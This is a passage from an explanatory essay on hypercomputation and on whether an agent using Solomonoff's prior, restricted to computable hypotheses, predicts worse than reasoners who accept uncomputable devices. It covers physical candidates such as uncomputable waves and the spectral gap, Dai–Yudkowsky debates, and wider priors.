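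Some mistakes could stay hidden forever. For example, the 215-state machine runs forever, but the ZF axioms of set theory cannot prove that it does. Suppose a faulty box answers that this machine halts, but correctly answers no when we ask whether it halts within a thousand steps or within 10^100 steps. Running the machine would never expose the false answer, and only a proof from axioms stronger than ZF could expose it.

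### Trusting a theory instead of a test

Martin Davis, who named the halting problem, was the best-known critic of hypercomputers, machines that would compute something no Turing machine can. In *reply to Toby Ord re hypercomputation*, he argued that we can only observe finitely many outputs, so it would be very hard to be sure that an alleged hypercomputer really is one. According to *The Myth of Hypercomputation*, a discussion of Davis's work on the Foundations of Mathematics mailing list, Davis also quoted the logician Dana Scott making essentially the same argument.

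The philosopher Toby Ord had answered that being unable to recognise such a machine doesn't count against the possibility that it exists. Ord is right, but his point doesn't help a buyer decide whether to believe the aliens.

Finite tests can't prove that a pocket calculator adds correctly either, but we still trust calculators. Joe Shipman argued on the same mailing list in 1998 that we could trust an oracle in the same way, through a mathematical theory of how the device works. Vorobey (1998) disagreed in *Church-Turing hypothesis*, arguing that we trust a computer because we have proved its algorithm correct, and that an algorithm is separate from any physical device.

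An oracle has no algorithm that we could prove correct, so our trust in it would rest entirely on physics. That seems to me a reason for caution, but not for a prior of zero.

It would be reasonable to believe that some arrangement of matter solves the halting problem if a well-tested theory implied that it did and the arrangement passed every test. This leaves open whether physics offers anything like such a theory.

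### A wave with an uncomputable height

The most famous candidate comes from the wave equation, which describes how sound and light spread. Pour-El and Richards (1981), in *The wave equation with computable initial data such that its unique solution is not computable*, found a wave that starts out computable but later is not. *On non-detectability of non-computability and the degree of non-computability of solutions* (2022) gives a precise version, in which the wave's height at the origin at time 2π is an uncomputable number.

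The trick is that a computable curve can have an uncomputable slope. Suppose the initial wave is at rest and looks the same in every direction, with height f(r) at distance r from the centre. In suitable units, the height at the centre at a later time t is

f(t) + t × f′(t),

where f′ is the slope of f. Now we build f from tiny wiggles around the distance 2π. If the nth program halts at step t, we add a wiggle whose slope at exactly 2π is 2^−n, but whose height is at most 2^−(n+t) anywhere. For example, if program 3 halts at step 20, its wiggle has a slope of 1/8 but is less than a millionth high.

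The curve f is computable. After running all the programs for 20 steps, we know its height everywhere to within about a millionth, because the wiggles we haven't found yet are tiny. But its slope at 2π is an uncomputable number, whose nth binary digit is 1 if the nth program halts. The wiggles are zero at 2π, so the height at the centre at time 2π is 2π times this slope.

Could an engineer use such a wave to solve the halting problem? Weihrauch (2000) considered three ways to try in *non-computable waves*:

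- Start with exactly the right wave. This would require infinitely many exact properties, and measurement can guarantee only finitely many.
- Start with waves whose heights get closer and closer to the right ones. The later waves need not settle down, because tiny differences in height can hide large differences in slope.
- Start with waves whose heights and slopes both get closer to the right ones. The later waves do settle down, but no program can tell the engineer which slopes to aim for.

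The result also depends on how we measure closeness. *Re: non-computable waves* (Ketland, 2000), summarising Pour-El and Richards's later book, explains that a computable start always leads to a computable wave if we compare waves by their energy instead of their greatest difference in height. Energy depends on slope, so a steep wiggle counts even if it is very low. nLab's *computable physics* reports an argument by Weihrauch and Ning Zhong that this kind of difference matters, and that the original result uses the wrong notion of computability for physics.

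*Physical Computability Theses*, by Copeland and Shagrir, discusses the philosopher Itamar Pitowsky's objections that such a complicated initial wave would be unlikely to arise naturally and that physicists never measure more than a few decimal digits. Pitowsky still thought the example showed that physical laws need not preserve computability. That is a fair reading of the mathematics, but it gives no reason to expect an uncomputable measurement.

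### Questions about an endless future or an infinite material

Other examples involve systems that a program can simulate. Copeland and Shagrir describe a design by Cristopher Moore in which a particle bounces between mirrors in a square, and its position encodes the state of a universal Turing machine. A program can follow the particle bounce by bounce, but no program can determine, for every starting position, whether the particle will ever enter the region that represents halting. Even following the particle requires great precision, because each round doubles any error in the starting position.

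In *Undecidability of the Spectral Gap*, Cubitt, Perez-Garcia and Wolf (2015) found a similar problem in a property that physicists care about. The spectral gap of a material is the difference between its lowest possible energy and the next lowest. In a gapped system, this difference stays above some fixed positive amount however large the sample is. In a gapless system, the possible energies of an infinitely large sample form a continuous range starting at the lowest.

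For every whole number n, Cubitt and colleagues give a computable recipe for the forces between neighbouring particles on a square grid. The system has a gap of at least 1 if a universal machine halts on the input n, and is gapless if the machine never halts. A program that could always distinguish the two cases would therefore solve the halting problem.

The forces make the lowest-energy state contain a record of the machine's computation. They also arrange the particles in a pattern of squares of ever larger sizes, each with its own copy of the computation and a tape as long as one edge. If the machine halts, every square large enough for the computation to finish adds a little energy. A large grid contains many such squares, so these amounts add up. Further forces convert the difference in total energy between the halting and non-halting cases into a gap.

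On any finite grid, the energies come from a finite table of numbers, and a program can calculate them as accurately as we like. A laboratory with a sample of this material would therefore measure only computable quantities. But no program can calculate, in general, the size at which a system that has looked gapless suddenly develops a gap.

The problem remains even when the material has no edges. In *The bulk spectral gap is certifiable from above but uncomputable from below*, Xu, Schötz and colleagues (2026) studied a gap defined for an infinite material without edges. They found an algorithm whose upper limits on this gap get as close to the true value as we like. But no algorithm can do the same with lower limits, and recognising that the gap is zero is exactly as hard as the halting problem.

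Cubitt and colleagues acknowledge that their materials are highly artificial and that small changes in the forces might destroy the result. Such changes do destroy it in a later one-dimensional version. Castilla-Castellano and Lucia (2026) explain in *Instability of the undecidable behavior of the spectral gap in 1D* that this version uses markers to divide a chain of particles into segments. Each marker raises the energy by a certain amount, and each segment lowers it by exactly that amount plus a tiny extra. For a segment of ten particles, the extra reduction is at most about 2^−1024.

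Adding an energy penalty of 10^−300 per marker is therefore enough to stop every segment of ten or more particles from lowering the total energy. Computations that need a longer segment then no longer affect the gap, so a program can determine whether there is a gap by checking finitely many short chains. Castilla-Castellano and Lucia don't know whether the two-dimensional result is equally fragile. They think no comparably simple change would disrupt it, because it relies on a rigid pattern rather than one exact cancellation.

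### Random outcomes

Quantum measurements may produce uncomputable sequences. Copeland and Shagrir cite a 1940 result by Alonzo Church that every infinite, genuinely random sequence is uncomputable. If some physical system can keep producing random bits forever, no program can print the same sequence. Such a system would disprove Copeland and Shagrir's bold thesis, that a universal machine can simulate every finite physical system. They consider it an open question whether such systems exist.

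Random bits are the weakest case for widening an AI's hypothesis class. An AI limited to computable hypotheses can already believe that each bit is a fair coin toss, and random bits provide no way to solve the halting problem.

Outcomes that look random could, however, follow an uncomputable pattern. If a series of measurements gave the digits of Chaitin's Ω, the results would pass every computable test of randomness. Physicists would have no reason to suspect a pattern unless they compared the results with the few known digits of Ω.

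### Infinitely many steps near a black hole

The imaginary machine that takes half as long over each step as over the last could answer halting questions. General relativity may allow something similar without the ever-faster steps, because it permits spacetimes in which one traveller's endless future lies entirely within another's finite past. Copeland and Shagrir describe how two computers could use this. The first sends a program to the second, which has endless time to run it and sends back a signal only if the program halts. If no signal has arrived after an hour on the first computer's clock, the program never halts.

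István Németi and colleagues have proposed building such a pair around a huge, slowly rotating black hole, and they hold that this would not conflict with accepted physics. There are several objections:

- John Earman and John Norton pointed out that the signal would gain so much energy on the way that it might destroy the receiver.
- A computation with no limit on its length needs unlimited memory, and therefore unlimited matter or energy. This seems to conflict with basic principles of quantum gravity.

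Németi and others have offered solutions to both problems, but they remain controversial.

Davis gave black holes of this kind as an example of the "astounding" development needed to overturn the present consensus. Until something like that happens, he thought, the burden of proof lies heavily on those who believe in hypercomputation. He also objected, in *Why there is no such discipline as hypercomputation*, that many proposed machines produce uncomputable outputs only because someone has supplied uncomputable inputs. This objection applies well to a machine that reads the digits of an uncomputable constant, but not to the black-hole design, which needs no such input and relies on endless time instead.

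### Is the universe an algorithm?

Faizal, Krauss and colleagues (2025), in *Consequences of Undecidability in Physics on the Theory of Everything*, claim to have a general argument that makes such machines unnecessary. They treat a future theory of quantum gravity as a formal system with a list of axioms. By Gödel's theorem, if the system is consistent and includes arithmetic, it cannot prove some true statements. They take some of these statements to be physical facts, such as the detailed states of black holes, and conclude that no algorithm can fully describe the universe and that it therefore cannot be a computer simulation. They propose adding a non-algorithmic "truth predicate" to physics to certify the truths that the system cannot prove.

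Redden (2025), in *Provability vs. Execution*, objects that this argument confuses what a theory can prove with what a program can carry out. The Game of Life is a grid of cells that live or die according to simple rules. No program can decide, for every starting pattern, whether it will settle down. But any computer can run the game, because working out the next step doesn't require knowing this. To show that a program can't simulate the universe, Faizal and colleagues would need a physical process whose next step depends on solving an undecidable problem.

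Redden's objection succeeds. The spectral gap, which Faizal and colleagues cite in support, is like the Game of Life in that a program can calculate the energies of every finite grid. Their paper also misstates Chaitin's theorem, claiming that a theory can't settle any sentence whose Kolmogorov complexity is above a certain limit. If s is a string of a million coin tosses, the sentence "s equals s" almost certainly has enormous complexity, but its proof is trivial. The theorem restricts only proofs that particular strings have high complexity.

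Demis Hassabis, who heads Google DeepMind, takes the opposite view. In *Demis Hassabis Is Wrong About Computability*, Walczak quotes him as saying on the company's podcast that "nobody's found anything in the universe that's non-computable so far". Walczak objects that no recipe reliably tells us which jokes will be funny or which research will pay off. But this shows only that nobody knows such a recipe. Walczak also accepts that Hassabis was making a claim about physics, not denying that undecidable problems exist.

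Hassabis's statement accurately describes what physicists have found, but it is weaker evidence for a computable universe than it sounds, because every finite set of measurements fits some computable rule. Physicists who encountered an uncomputable process might well record it as noise, or as a constant that no theory explains.

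## Does an agent limited to computable hypotheses predict worse?

An AI with Solomonoff's prior can never believe that the aliens' box is a halting oracle, but it may still predict as well as someone who believes it is. The AI safety researcher Eliezer Yudkowsky argued this in 2009, replying to a mailing-list message from Wei Dai. In *Berry's Paradox and universal distribution*, Dai (2009) had agreed with Demski that there is no reason to assume the universe is computable, so a truly universal prior should allow for an uncomputable one.

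Yudkowsky answered that Solomonoff's prior doesn't assume a computable universe. It is meant to do at least as well as any computable way of assigning probabilities to what happens. On this view, a hypothesis is a method of prediction, not a possible world. Someone who has tested the box and believes in it has a belief about something uncomputable, but if their reasoning is computable, some program makes the same predictions, and the agent already has that program among its hypotheses.

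Dai accepted that a computable human who came to believe in uncomputable physics would gain no advantage over Solomonoff's predictor in a prediction game. But Dai soon produced several games in which the human seemed to win.

### A bound that holds on every sequence

Yudkowsky's claim follows from dominance. If a rival predictor ν has weight w in the Solomonoff prior M, then M(x) is at least w × ν(x) for every string x. Taking minus the base-2 logarithm of both sides turns these probabilities into total log losses:

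loss of M on x ≤ loss of ν on x + log₂(1/w).

For a rival with a weight of 2^−1000, the last term is 1,000 bits. The agent's total loss never exceeds the rival's by more than this, however many symbols it sees. Over a million symbols, that is an average of at most 0.001 bits per symbol.

The derivation of the bound makes no assumption about where the sequence x comes from. The sequence can be uncomputable, and *Understanding Generalization Requires Universal Induction* points out that an adversary may even choose it. The theorem that the agent's predictions converge to the true probabilities needs a computable source. But the bound is weaker than that theorem because it only compares the agent with its computable rivals, so if they all predict badly, the agent may too.

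*Solomonoff Induction, by Shane Legg*, a 2011 post by LessWrong contributor cousin_it, says that Yudkowsky's claim is correct but tricky to prove. We can define M using programs that each print one exact sequence, and these look more like possible worlds than like reasoners that assign probabilities. Data compression connects the two views. If a predictor gives the data a probability of 1/8, about three extra bits are enough to pick out those data from everything the predictor allows. A program that contains the predictor, a decoder and those three bits therefore prints the data exactly. So each probabilistic reasoner appears in M as a large family of programs, and the total weight of the programs in that family that print any given data is proportional to the probability the reasoner assigns to those data.

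The bound can be too loose to be useful. If a full description of someone's brain took 10^15 bits, the bound would allow that person a lead of 10^15 bits, far more than anyone could build up in a lifetime of yes-or-no predictions. *Understanding Generalization Requires Universal Induction* gives a tighter bound, in which the agent's extra loss is at most a fixed constant plus the information about the data that the rival's program contains and the agent lacks. A rival whose code includes next year's sports results could beat the agent at predicting them, but an equally long list of irrelevant random numbers would give it no advantage. The paper also lets the agent consult background information, such as a snapshot of the web, which removes any lead that a rival gets from the same information.

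### An orb that emits the digits of Ω

Suppose astronomers find an orb that emits the binary digits of Chaitin's Ω. This isn't among the agent's hypotheses, but even a person who correctly identifies the sequence can't predict it, apart from the few digits that mathematicians have worked out. No computable predictor does much better on the remaining digits than a coin toss. The agent includes the fair coin among its hypotheses, so it does at most a fixed number of bits worse than the coin.

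Knowing the digits could still help the person predict other things. The person could use them to work out whether particular programs halt, and so predict, for example, that mathematicians will never find a counterexample to some conjecture.

The agent can learn to do the same. One program in its prior treats each of the orb's digits as a coin toss, then uses the digits it has seen to work out which programs halt, by the procedure described earlier. This program doesn't need to contain Ω, because it reads the digits from the data. It would get stuck if the orb's digits were wrong and gave a number larger than Ω, but Solomonoff's prior allows programs that get stuck.

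The agent can learn to rely on the orb even though it gives no probability to the hypothesis that the orb emits Ω. People often object that such an agent has to treat the orb's past successes as a coincidence, so it seems to have no reason to expect the next digits to be useful. But the agent weighs programs by how well they predict, whatever the reason for their success. Suppose the program that relies on the orb starts with 2^−1000 times the weight of a rival that ignores the orb and gives every halting question a probability of one half. Each correct answer doubles the first program's weight relative to the rival's. After 1,020 correct answers, the first program outweighs the rival by about a million to one, and it uses the orb's next digits too.

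A better objection is that the ideal agent rarely needs the orb. If observers confirm that a program halts by running it, a computable hypothesis could have predicted the result by running the program too, since the ideal agent has unlimited time. So the clearest examples involve two uncomputable things. Suppose a second orb repeats each digit of the first a moment later. One computable hypothesis assigns even odds to each digit of the first orb and predicts that the second will copy it. This hypothesis loses one bit per pair of digits, and the agent's total loss is greater by at most a fixed number of bits.

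### Patterns that cover only some of the bits

If we alternate the digits of the two orbs, every even bit repeats the one before it. In *Universal Prediction of Selected Bits*, Lattimore, Hutter and Gavane (2011) asked whether Solomonoff's predictor learns this rule even if the odd bits follow no computable pattern and don't behave like coin tosses. They point out that any child would learn it. The question also matters for classification, where a system sees images one at a time and predicts each one's label. The labels may follow a simple rule even when no simple rule generates the images.

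The log-loss bound does not settle this, because it limits only the total loss over all the bits. A rival that gives each odd bit a probability of one half and predicts each even bit correctly with certainty has a total loss of a million bits over a million pairs. If the agent found some structure in the odd bits and lost only 0.9 bits on each, it could lose 0.1 bits on each even bit and still match the rival's total.

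Lattimore and colleagues proved that the unnormalised predictor, which uses M without rescaling its probabilities, can fail to learn the rule. Their proof starts from strings after which M gives almost no probability to any further symbol:

```
starve(n):   start with an empty string z
             whenever an estimate of M(z0) or M(z1) rises above 2^−n,
                 add the opposite bit to z
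```

Each new bit excludes more than 2^−n of the prior, so z gains fewer than 2^n bits before it stops growing. M(z0) and M(z1) are then both at most 2^−n. But the procedure is a short program that prints z and then nothing more. If that program is 60 bits long for n = 100, M(z) is at least 2^−60, while M(z0) and M(z1) add up to at most 2^−99. After seeing z, the predictor therefore assigns a probability of less than one in 500 billion to there being another symbol.

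Lattimore and colleagues joined suitable strings of this kind and wrote every bit twice, so every even bit of the resulting sequence repeats the one before it. At infinitely many even positions, M's probability for the correct bit is below 1 by at least a fixed margin. M loses probability to programs that have stopped printing, but it doesn't come to favour the wrong bit.

Rescaling the two probabilities so that they add up to 1, as Solomonoff did, solves the problem. The normalised predictor's probability for the correct even bit approaches 1, whatever the odd bits are. It also learns any other computable rule that predicts infinitely many of the bits and is never wrong when it makes a prediction. To prove this, Lattimore and colleagues compare the programs that break the rule with those that have printed the data correctly so far. Because the rule is computable, we can detect when a program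 first breaks it and stop the program there. This turns each rule-breaking program into one that prints a single string and halts, and along any infinite sequence the total weight of such programs becomes negligible compared with M.

The theorem doesn't establish how quickly the predictor learns. The paper also left open whether the theorem covers random partial patterns or rules whose programs sometimes fail to produce an output. *Solomonoff Induction with Reflective Oracles* (Kusum, 2026) proved a version for random patterns, but for a different predictor.

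### A sequence that contradicts the agent

In each round of Dai's first game, the agent names the symbol it considers more likely, and the next symbol is always the other one. This sequence is uncomputable, because generating it requires knowing exactly what the agent will guess.

A person who always guesses 0 does better than the agent. Whenever the agent guesses 0, a 1 follows, and after enough 1s the agent guesses 1. Then a 0 comes up, and the person is right. This happens again and again, so the person's lead in correct guesses grows without limit.

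Yudkowsky replied that the proper measure is log loss. Suppose the fair-coin hypothesis has a weight of 2^−10 in the agent's prior. After n rounds, the agent has lost at most n + 10 bits. It has also lost at least one bit in every round, because it never gives the actual symbol a probability above one half. Its losses beyond one bit per round therefore total at most 10 bits over the whole infinite sequence. This means it can give the actual symbol a probability below 0.49 in at most 343 rounds, and in every other round the probability is between 0.49 and 0.5. So the agent makes unboundedly more errors than the person, but its log loss exceeds that of any computable rival by only a finite amount.

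In *Does Solomonoff always win?*, posted two days after the remarks on Yudkowsky's proof, cousin_it compared three games:

| Game | How far ahead a computable rival of weight w can get, on any sequence |
|---|---|
| State a probability for each symbol, scored by log loss | log₂(1/w) bits |
| Bet any part of your money on each symbol at even odds | 1/w times the agent's money |
| Guess each symbol, winning or losing $1 | No limit |

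The second game is equivalent to the first. If the agent gives a 1 the probability p, where p is more than one half, it bets the fraction 2p − 1 of its money on a 1. Its money is then multiplied by twice the probability it gave to the symbol that appears, which is 2p for a 1 and 2(1 − p) for a 0. Against the contrary sequence, an agent that starts with $1,024 always keeps at least $1, because its bets shrink as it becomes undecided.

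In the third game, the agent has to bet a whole dollar each round, even when it gives the two symbols probabilities of 0.4999 and 0.5001. After 1,000 rounds it has lost $1,000. One of the symbols has come up at least 500 times, so someone who always guessed that symbol would have at least broken even.

Commenters disagreed about whether the third game is fair. One objected that it turns tiny differences in probability into full errors, and another replied that people also have to choose in real life. An agent that tossed a coin in near-ties would break even on average in those rounds, provided the sequence did not depend on its tosses.

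Yudkowsky suspected that results like this arise only if the environment is an adversary more intelligent than the agent. As cousin_it fairly objects, that doesn't justify dismissing them, because calling such environments rare requires a prior over uncomputable worlds, which nobody has. But the same construction defeats every deterministic guesser, including one with a much wider hypothesis class, so the game is no evidence that the restriction to computable hypotheses is the problem.

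### A bet on busy beaver numbers

Yudkowsky asked for a more natural example, and Dai offered one without an adversary. The sequence consists of runs of 1s, each followed by a single 0. The run lengths are the busy beaver numbers S(1), S(2), S(4), S(8) and so on, so the first three runs have 1, 6 and 107 ones, and the fourth is unimaginably long. In each round, a bet on 1 pays 2^−100 whatever the symbol is. A bet on 0 pays 1 if the symbol is 0 and nothing otherwise.

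Someone who knows how the sequence works should bet on 1 in all but the first few rounds. Betting on 0 throughout the fourth run would bring in 1 when the run ended, while betting on 1 would bring in S(8) × 2^−100, which is vastly more.

The agent bets on 0 whenever it assigns 0 a probability above 2^−100. Dai expected this to happen at every point that a short program can pick out from the earlier runs, such as when the current run is exactly twice as long as the previous one. The agent wins nothing from these bets and gives up 2^−100 on each. It also misses the actual 0s, because they come at points too complex for it to assign 0 a high enough probability. Dai concluded that the agent falls behind the person without limit. Yudkowsky did not answer this example in the thread.

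But the argument has a gap, because the agent can learn from its failed bets. The rule "when the current run is exactly twice as long as the last, a 1 comes next" is computable and always right, though it predicts only some of the symbols. The theorem that Lattimore and colleagues proved two years later therefore applies to it, so the agent's probability for a 0 at those points approaches zero. Once that probability falls below 2^−100, the agent stops betting on 0 there.

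The same holds for any other point that a program can always work out from the earlier runs. Busy beaver numbers outgrow every computable function, so each such program eventually stops picking the right point, and the agent learns to ignore that program. The theorem doesn't cover points picked by programs that give no answer for some of the earlier runs, so the agent's losses might still grow without limit, though Dai's examples don't show that they do.

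### Beliefs without numbers

Dai's third challenge was that the bound applies only to rivals who state their probabilities as numbers. A person could believe that the next symbol is 0 with probability 1/S(100), where S(100) is the busy beaver number for 100 states, without being able to calculate that number.

The bound still applies to a single belief like this. S(100) is one fixed number, and some program computes it by storing the table of the record-setting 100-state machine, running the machine and counting its steps. The table takes about 1,700 bits. Nobody knows which table is right, but the agent's prior includes a program that uses it.

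A forecaster who uses a different uncomputable quantity in every round does escape the bound. When asked for the probability that the orb's next digit is a 1, a person could always answer "the corresponding digit of Ω", which is either 0 or 1. If the scorer accepted this answer, the person would have a perfect score, while the agent would lose about one bit per digit. But the answer doesn't help anyone choose between 0 and 1 before the digit appears. A commenter on *Does Solomonoff always win?* noted that if the rules allow such notation, an agent that mixes all the forecasts the notation can express does at most a constant worse than any of them.

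Dai's point is stronger when applied to decisions. Suppose a bet on 0 costs 1 and pays S(101) if it wins, and the probability of winning is 1/S(100). Its expected payoff, S(101)/S(100), is more than 1 because adding a state to a machine can always make it run at least one step longer. So the person can prove that the bet is worth taking without calculating either number. The log-loss bound compares probabilities and does not guarantee that the agent would choose as well as this person.

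Yudkowsky wanted a concrete decision problem in which the agent clearly does worse, and found Dai's proposal hard to assess without one. Demski suggested treating such beliefs as incompletely specified probabilities, about which the person can prove some facts but not others, but found it hard to see how they would lead to action. Dai conceded that a person often can't prove which of two options is better, and had no theory of how to choose in such cases.

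An actual oracle raises a similar problem about choices. If only the person can consult one, they can calculate Ω and predict every digit of the orb, while the agent can't. If both see the same questions and answers, the bound applies again. But an agent may have to decide what to ask, and one commenter pointed out that none of cousin_it's three games tests this, because their players only make guesses. Dai's later list, *Open Problems Related to Solomonoff Induction*, still includes the question of whether an AI that approximates Solomonoff's theory would do as well as any other agent we might build, even if it lacked what people would consider correct beliefs.

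### The guarantee belongs to an ideal

Yudkowsky's argument compares a computable reasoner with a predictor that no machine can run. Putnam's construction applies to any program that replaces this predictor, so the program loses the guarantee. According to *Understanding Generalization Requires Universal Induction*, the rival that defeats such a program takes only about as long to run as the program. Continually adding such rivals to the program's hypotheses would greatly increase its computing time without removing the problem.

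A computable mixture keeps the bound against the predictors it includes. If a method has a weight of 1/1,000 in the mixture, the mixture never falls more than about 10 bits behind it. But this would help an AI learn from the orb only if its designers included a method that uses the orb, or something close to it.

Getting very close to the ideal on average does not guarantee a small total error either, as the earlier example of a predictor that fails after a rare opening showed. Li and Teng also proved that for any fixed gap in average log loss, however small, there are infinitely many environments in which some predictor within that gap of the ideal makes a total squared error roughly proportional to 2^K. Here K is the length in bits of the environment's shortest description, so one more bit can double the worst-case error.

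## Would a wider class of hypotheses remove the limit?

An agent with Solomonoff's prior gives the aliens' box zero probability because no program in its class answers every halting question correctly. Researchers have suggested several priors over wider classes of hypotheses that allow for such a box, but each excludes some stronger device.

### Programs with a halting oracle

If every hypothesis is a program that can query a halting oracle as it runs, the agent can believe in the aliens' box, because a program can predict the box's answers by querying the oracle. The agent can also believe that an orb emits the digits of Ω.

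But a program with an oracle can also run forever, and the oracle answers questions only about ordinary programs. For example, suppose a program asks the oracle whether an ordinary program p halts on input 0, then 1, then 2, and stops at the first input on which p doesn't halt. This search runs forever exactly when p halts on every input, and no program with a halting oracle can decide whether that is true for every p. If the aliens offered a second box that could decide it, the agent would give the hypothesis that the box works a prior of zero. Dai rejected oracle-based priors in 2005 because they only move the problem up a level in this way.

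Putnam's argument still applies if we widen the class to all limit-computable predictors, meaning those whose predictions a program with a halting oracle could calculate. Solomonoff's predictor is one of these. Sterkenburg points out that no predictor in this class can learn everything the others can. Given any candidate, another program with the same oracle can use Putnam's construction to defeat it. The same proof works at every level of the arithmetical hierarchy.

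Solomonoff's solution of admitting programs that get stuck also has a version for each oracle. The resulting mixture belongs to the class of hypotheses it combines, but Kusum notes that computing its next-symbol probabilities requires a stronger oracle than the one those hypotheses use. This is true of every oracle whose answers are fixed rather than random.

### Programs that revise their output

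In *Algorithmic Theories of Everything*, the computer scientist Jürgen Schmidhuber widened the class without using an oracle. He let programs change bits they had already printed, which Solomonoff's machines can't do. A program describes a sequence if its output settles on that sequence, with each bit changing only finitely often. For example, a program could print a row of 0s, run all programs in parallel, and change the nth bit to 1 if the nth program halts. Each bit changes at most once and eventually shows whether its program halts, though we can't always tell whether a 0 is final. Programs of this kind describe exactly the sequences that a program with a halting oracle could print.

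In Schmidhuber's widest prior, each k-bit program whose output settles adds 2^−k to the probability of that output. To compute this prior, we would need to know which outputs settle. No program can work this out for every program, even if it may change its answer finitely often. Suppose some program S could. Then we could write:

```
waver(p):   repeat forever:
                get the latest answer from S on whether p settles when run on p
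                if the answer is "settles", flip the first output bit
                if the answer is "does not settle", change nothing
```

When waver runs on its own text, it keeps flipping the bit if S's final answer is "settles" and stops if the final answer is "does not settle", so S is wrong in both cases. This prior therefore gives zero probability to a device that correctly identifies which outputs settle. Schmidhuber also found that the prior is not limit computable, so even a program with a halting oracle could not compute it.

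A narrower version allows a program to revise its output only if the first bit that changes goes from 0 to 1. A program that lists the halting answers can meet this condition, and so can one that prints better and better estimates of Ω. Outputs revised this way always settle. The resulting prior dominates Solomonoff's and is still limit computable. If an orb emitted the digits of Ω, an agent with this prior would lose only a fixed number of bits in total, while Solomonoff's predictor would lose about one bit per digit.

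No real program could benefit from a wider class of hypotheses, because no computable predictor does much better than a coin toss on the digits of Ω.

Schmidhuber himself preferred to go in the opposite direction, and proposed a "speed prior" that gives less weight to anything that takes a long time to compute. He also pointed out that if the universe contained patterns that only the wider priors allow, we might be unable to prove it.

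### Descriptions in set theory

Dai's 2005 message also describes a prior that goes beyond all these levels by using set theory, a formal language in which mathematicians can define almost everything they study. Each description of an object adds n^−l to the object's prior, where n is the number of symbols in the alphabet and l is the description's length. With 50 symbols, a ten-symbol description would add about 10^−17. This prior gives some probability to the aliens' first box, the second box and every later box in the series, because set theory can define them all.

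To compute the prior, we would have to know which object each description picks out. A commenter on *Open Problems Related to Solomonoff Induction* asked about a description that picks out 0 if the continuum hypothesis is true and 1 if it is false. The continuum hypothesis is that no set is larger than the set of whole numbers but smaller than the set of real numbers. The standard axioms can neither prove nor refute it, unless they are inconsistent. Dai answered that the description should count towards whichever number is correct, even though we don't know which that is.

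Computing this prior would therefore require a device that determines whether any given statement of set theory is true. Dai had realised by 2005 that the prior gives such a device zero probability.

### The argument from Tarski's theorem

The device has no description in set theory because of Tarski's theorem, which applies to any sufficiently expressive formal language. If such a language could define which of its own sentences are true, we could construct a sentence that is true exactly when it is not true. Dai concluded that the same problem arises whichever language we choose for the hypotheses. A device that determines truth in that language has no description in it, so the agent gives it a prior of zero. If aliens claimed to have such a device, a person would give their claim a small but positive probability.

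Yudkowsky replied that zero might be the right answer. Suppose the device is part of the universe and correctly answers every question about that universe. We could ask it whether its answer to this very question will be "no". Neither "yes" nor "no" would be correct, so such a device can't exist.

This is a good objection to a device that answers questions about itself, but Dai's device determines truth only in the agent's language, and a stronger language could describe it without contradiction. Yudkowsky then suggested that the agent's language could describe a very similar device, one that identifies the sentences that hold in every set-sized model of the mathematical universe. Dai thought the two devices would give different answers about the claim that the axioms of set theory are false. He believed that all the axioms hold only in the universe of all sets, which is too large to be a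 set. If so, the claim would hold in every set-sized model even though it is false. Yudkowsky doubted that the axioms single out one universe in this way, and the two men left the question open.

Dai's argument works against any single fixed language, but it doesn't identify a device that every agent must rule out, because an agent with a stronger language could believe in that device.

### The argument from Berry's paradox

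Dai's other argument applies to any prior P over the whole numbers. Let x be the first number to which P gives a probability below 1/3^^^3, where 3^^^3 is a tower of exponents made of about 7.6 trillion 3s. Such a number must exist, because the probabilities can't add up to more than 1. This description of x is short, so a prior that favours short descriptions should give x a much higher probability. P does not, so P isn't a universal prior.

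One commenter objected that the description of x has to include a description of P, which might be long. But unless P's description is unimaginably long, its length is negligible compared to a number like 3^^^3.

Another commenter objected that Solomonoff's theory wouldn't count this as a description of x, because nobody can use it to compute x. Like the string missing from L(2,000), x is easy to specify in words, but no short program prints it. Dai answered that uncomputable physics might allow someone to build a device that finds x and shows it to us. Given this answer, the argument matters in practice only if such a device is possible, as it is in the story of the aliens' box.

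Demski questioned whether an object's prior should depend only on the length of its description. Dai replied with a version of the argument that uses only dominance. Here is a similar version with smaller numbers. We construct a new prior P′ by first giving each object half its probability under P. Then, for n = 1, 2, 3 and so on, we find a new object to which P gives probability less than 1/9^n, and add 1/3^n to its probability under P′. These additions total one half, so P′ sums to 1. P′ gives the nth of these objects more than 3^n times the probability that P does, so P does not dominate P′.

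Demski also suspected that x was not well defined. Logicians avoid the liar paradox with a series of languages, each able to define truth for the ones below it. Demski thought that x had no place in the series because its definition refers to every level. Dai answered that for any particular P, we can define x at most one level above P. Demski agreed that this gives an easy way to defeat any particular prior someone proposes.

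Solomonoff's prior M still dominates every hypothesis in its class, because P′ is outside that class. Estimates of M only rise, so an object that seems improbable now may later turn out not to be. The estimate of P′ for that object would then have to fall to remove the extra probability, which cannot happen if P′ is lower semicomputable.

No limit computable prior over strings dominates all the others. Schmidhuber presents a proof by Hutter that, for any such prior, we can construct another that it does not dominate. The second prior's estimates can fall as well as rise, so a program can move probability from one string to another whenever the first prior's estimates change. Widening the class this far therefore loses the dominating prior that Solomonoff's class has, though Schmidhuber's narrower class keeps one.

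Dai also looked for a natural place to stop, and suggested a language containing all the truths that computable minds can prove. Demski pointed out that this would include every truth that anyone can state, because each one is an axiom of some computable logic. The difficulty is knowing which axioms are true.

Demski allowed that a prior open to the Berry argument could still be acceptable if there were a good explanation of why this does no harm. The log-loss bound partly explains this for Solomonoff's prior, because it covers even computable rivals whose hypotheses include uncomputable devices.

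### Answering at random in borderline cases

Many of these proofs use a program that consults a supposedly perfect device about itself and then does the opposite. Fallenstein, Taylor and Christiano (2015), in *Reflective Oracles*, found a way to make such programs harmless. Their oracle answers questions about programs that can toss coins and consult the same oracle. Each question asks whether a program outputs 1 with a probability greater than some fraction p. For programs that always halt with a 0 or a 1, an oracle is reflective if it follows these rules:

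- If the probability is greater than p, the oracle always answers yes.
- If the probability is less than p, it always answers no.
- If the probability is exactly p, it may answer at random, with any odds.

A program can contain a copy of its own text, so we can write one that tries to contradict the oracle:

```
oppose:   ask whether oppose outputs 1 with a probability greater than one half
          if the answer is yes, output 0
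          if the answer is no, output 1
```

If this program output 1 with probability greater than one half, the oracle would always answer yes, and the program would always output 0. If the probability were less than one half, the oracle would always answer no, and the program would always output 1. Both cases are contradictory, so the probability must be exactly one half. The oracle then answers yes half the time, which the third rule allows.

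The oracle has to follow the rules for every program at once, and changing its odds for one question can change the behavior of many other programs. Fallenstein and colleagues used a fixed-point theorem to prove that some choice of odds is consistent for all of them.

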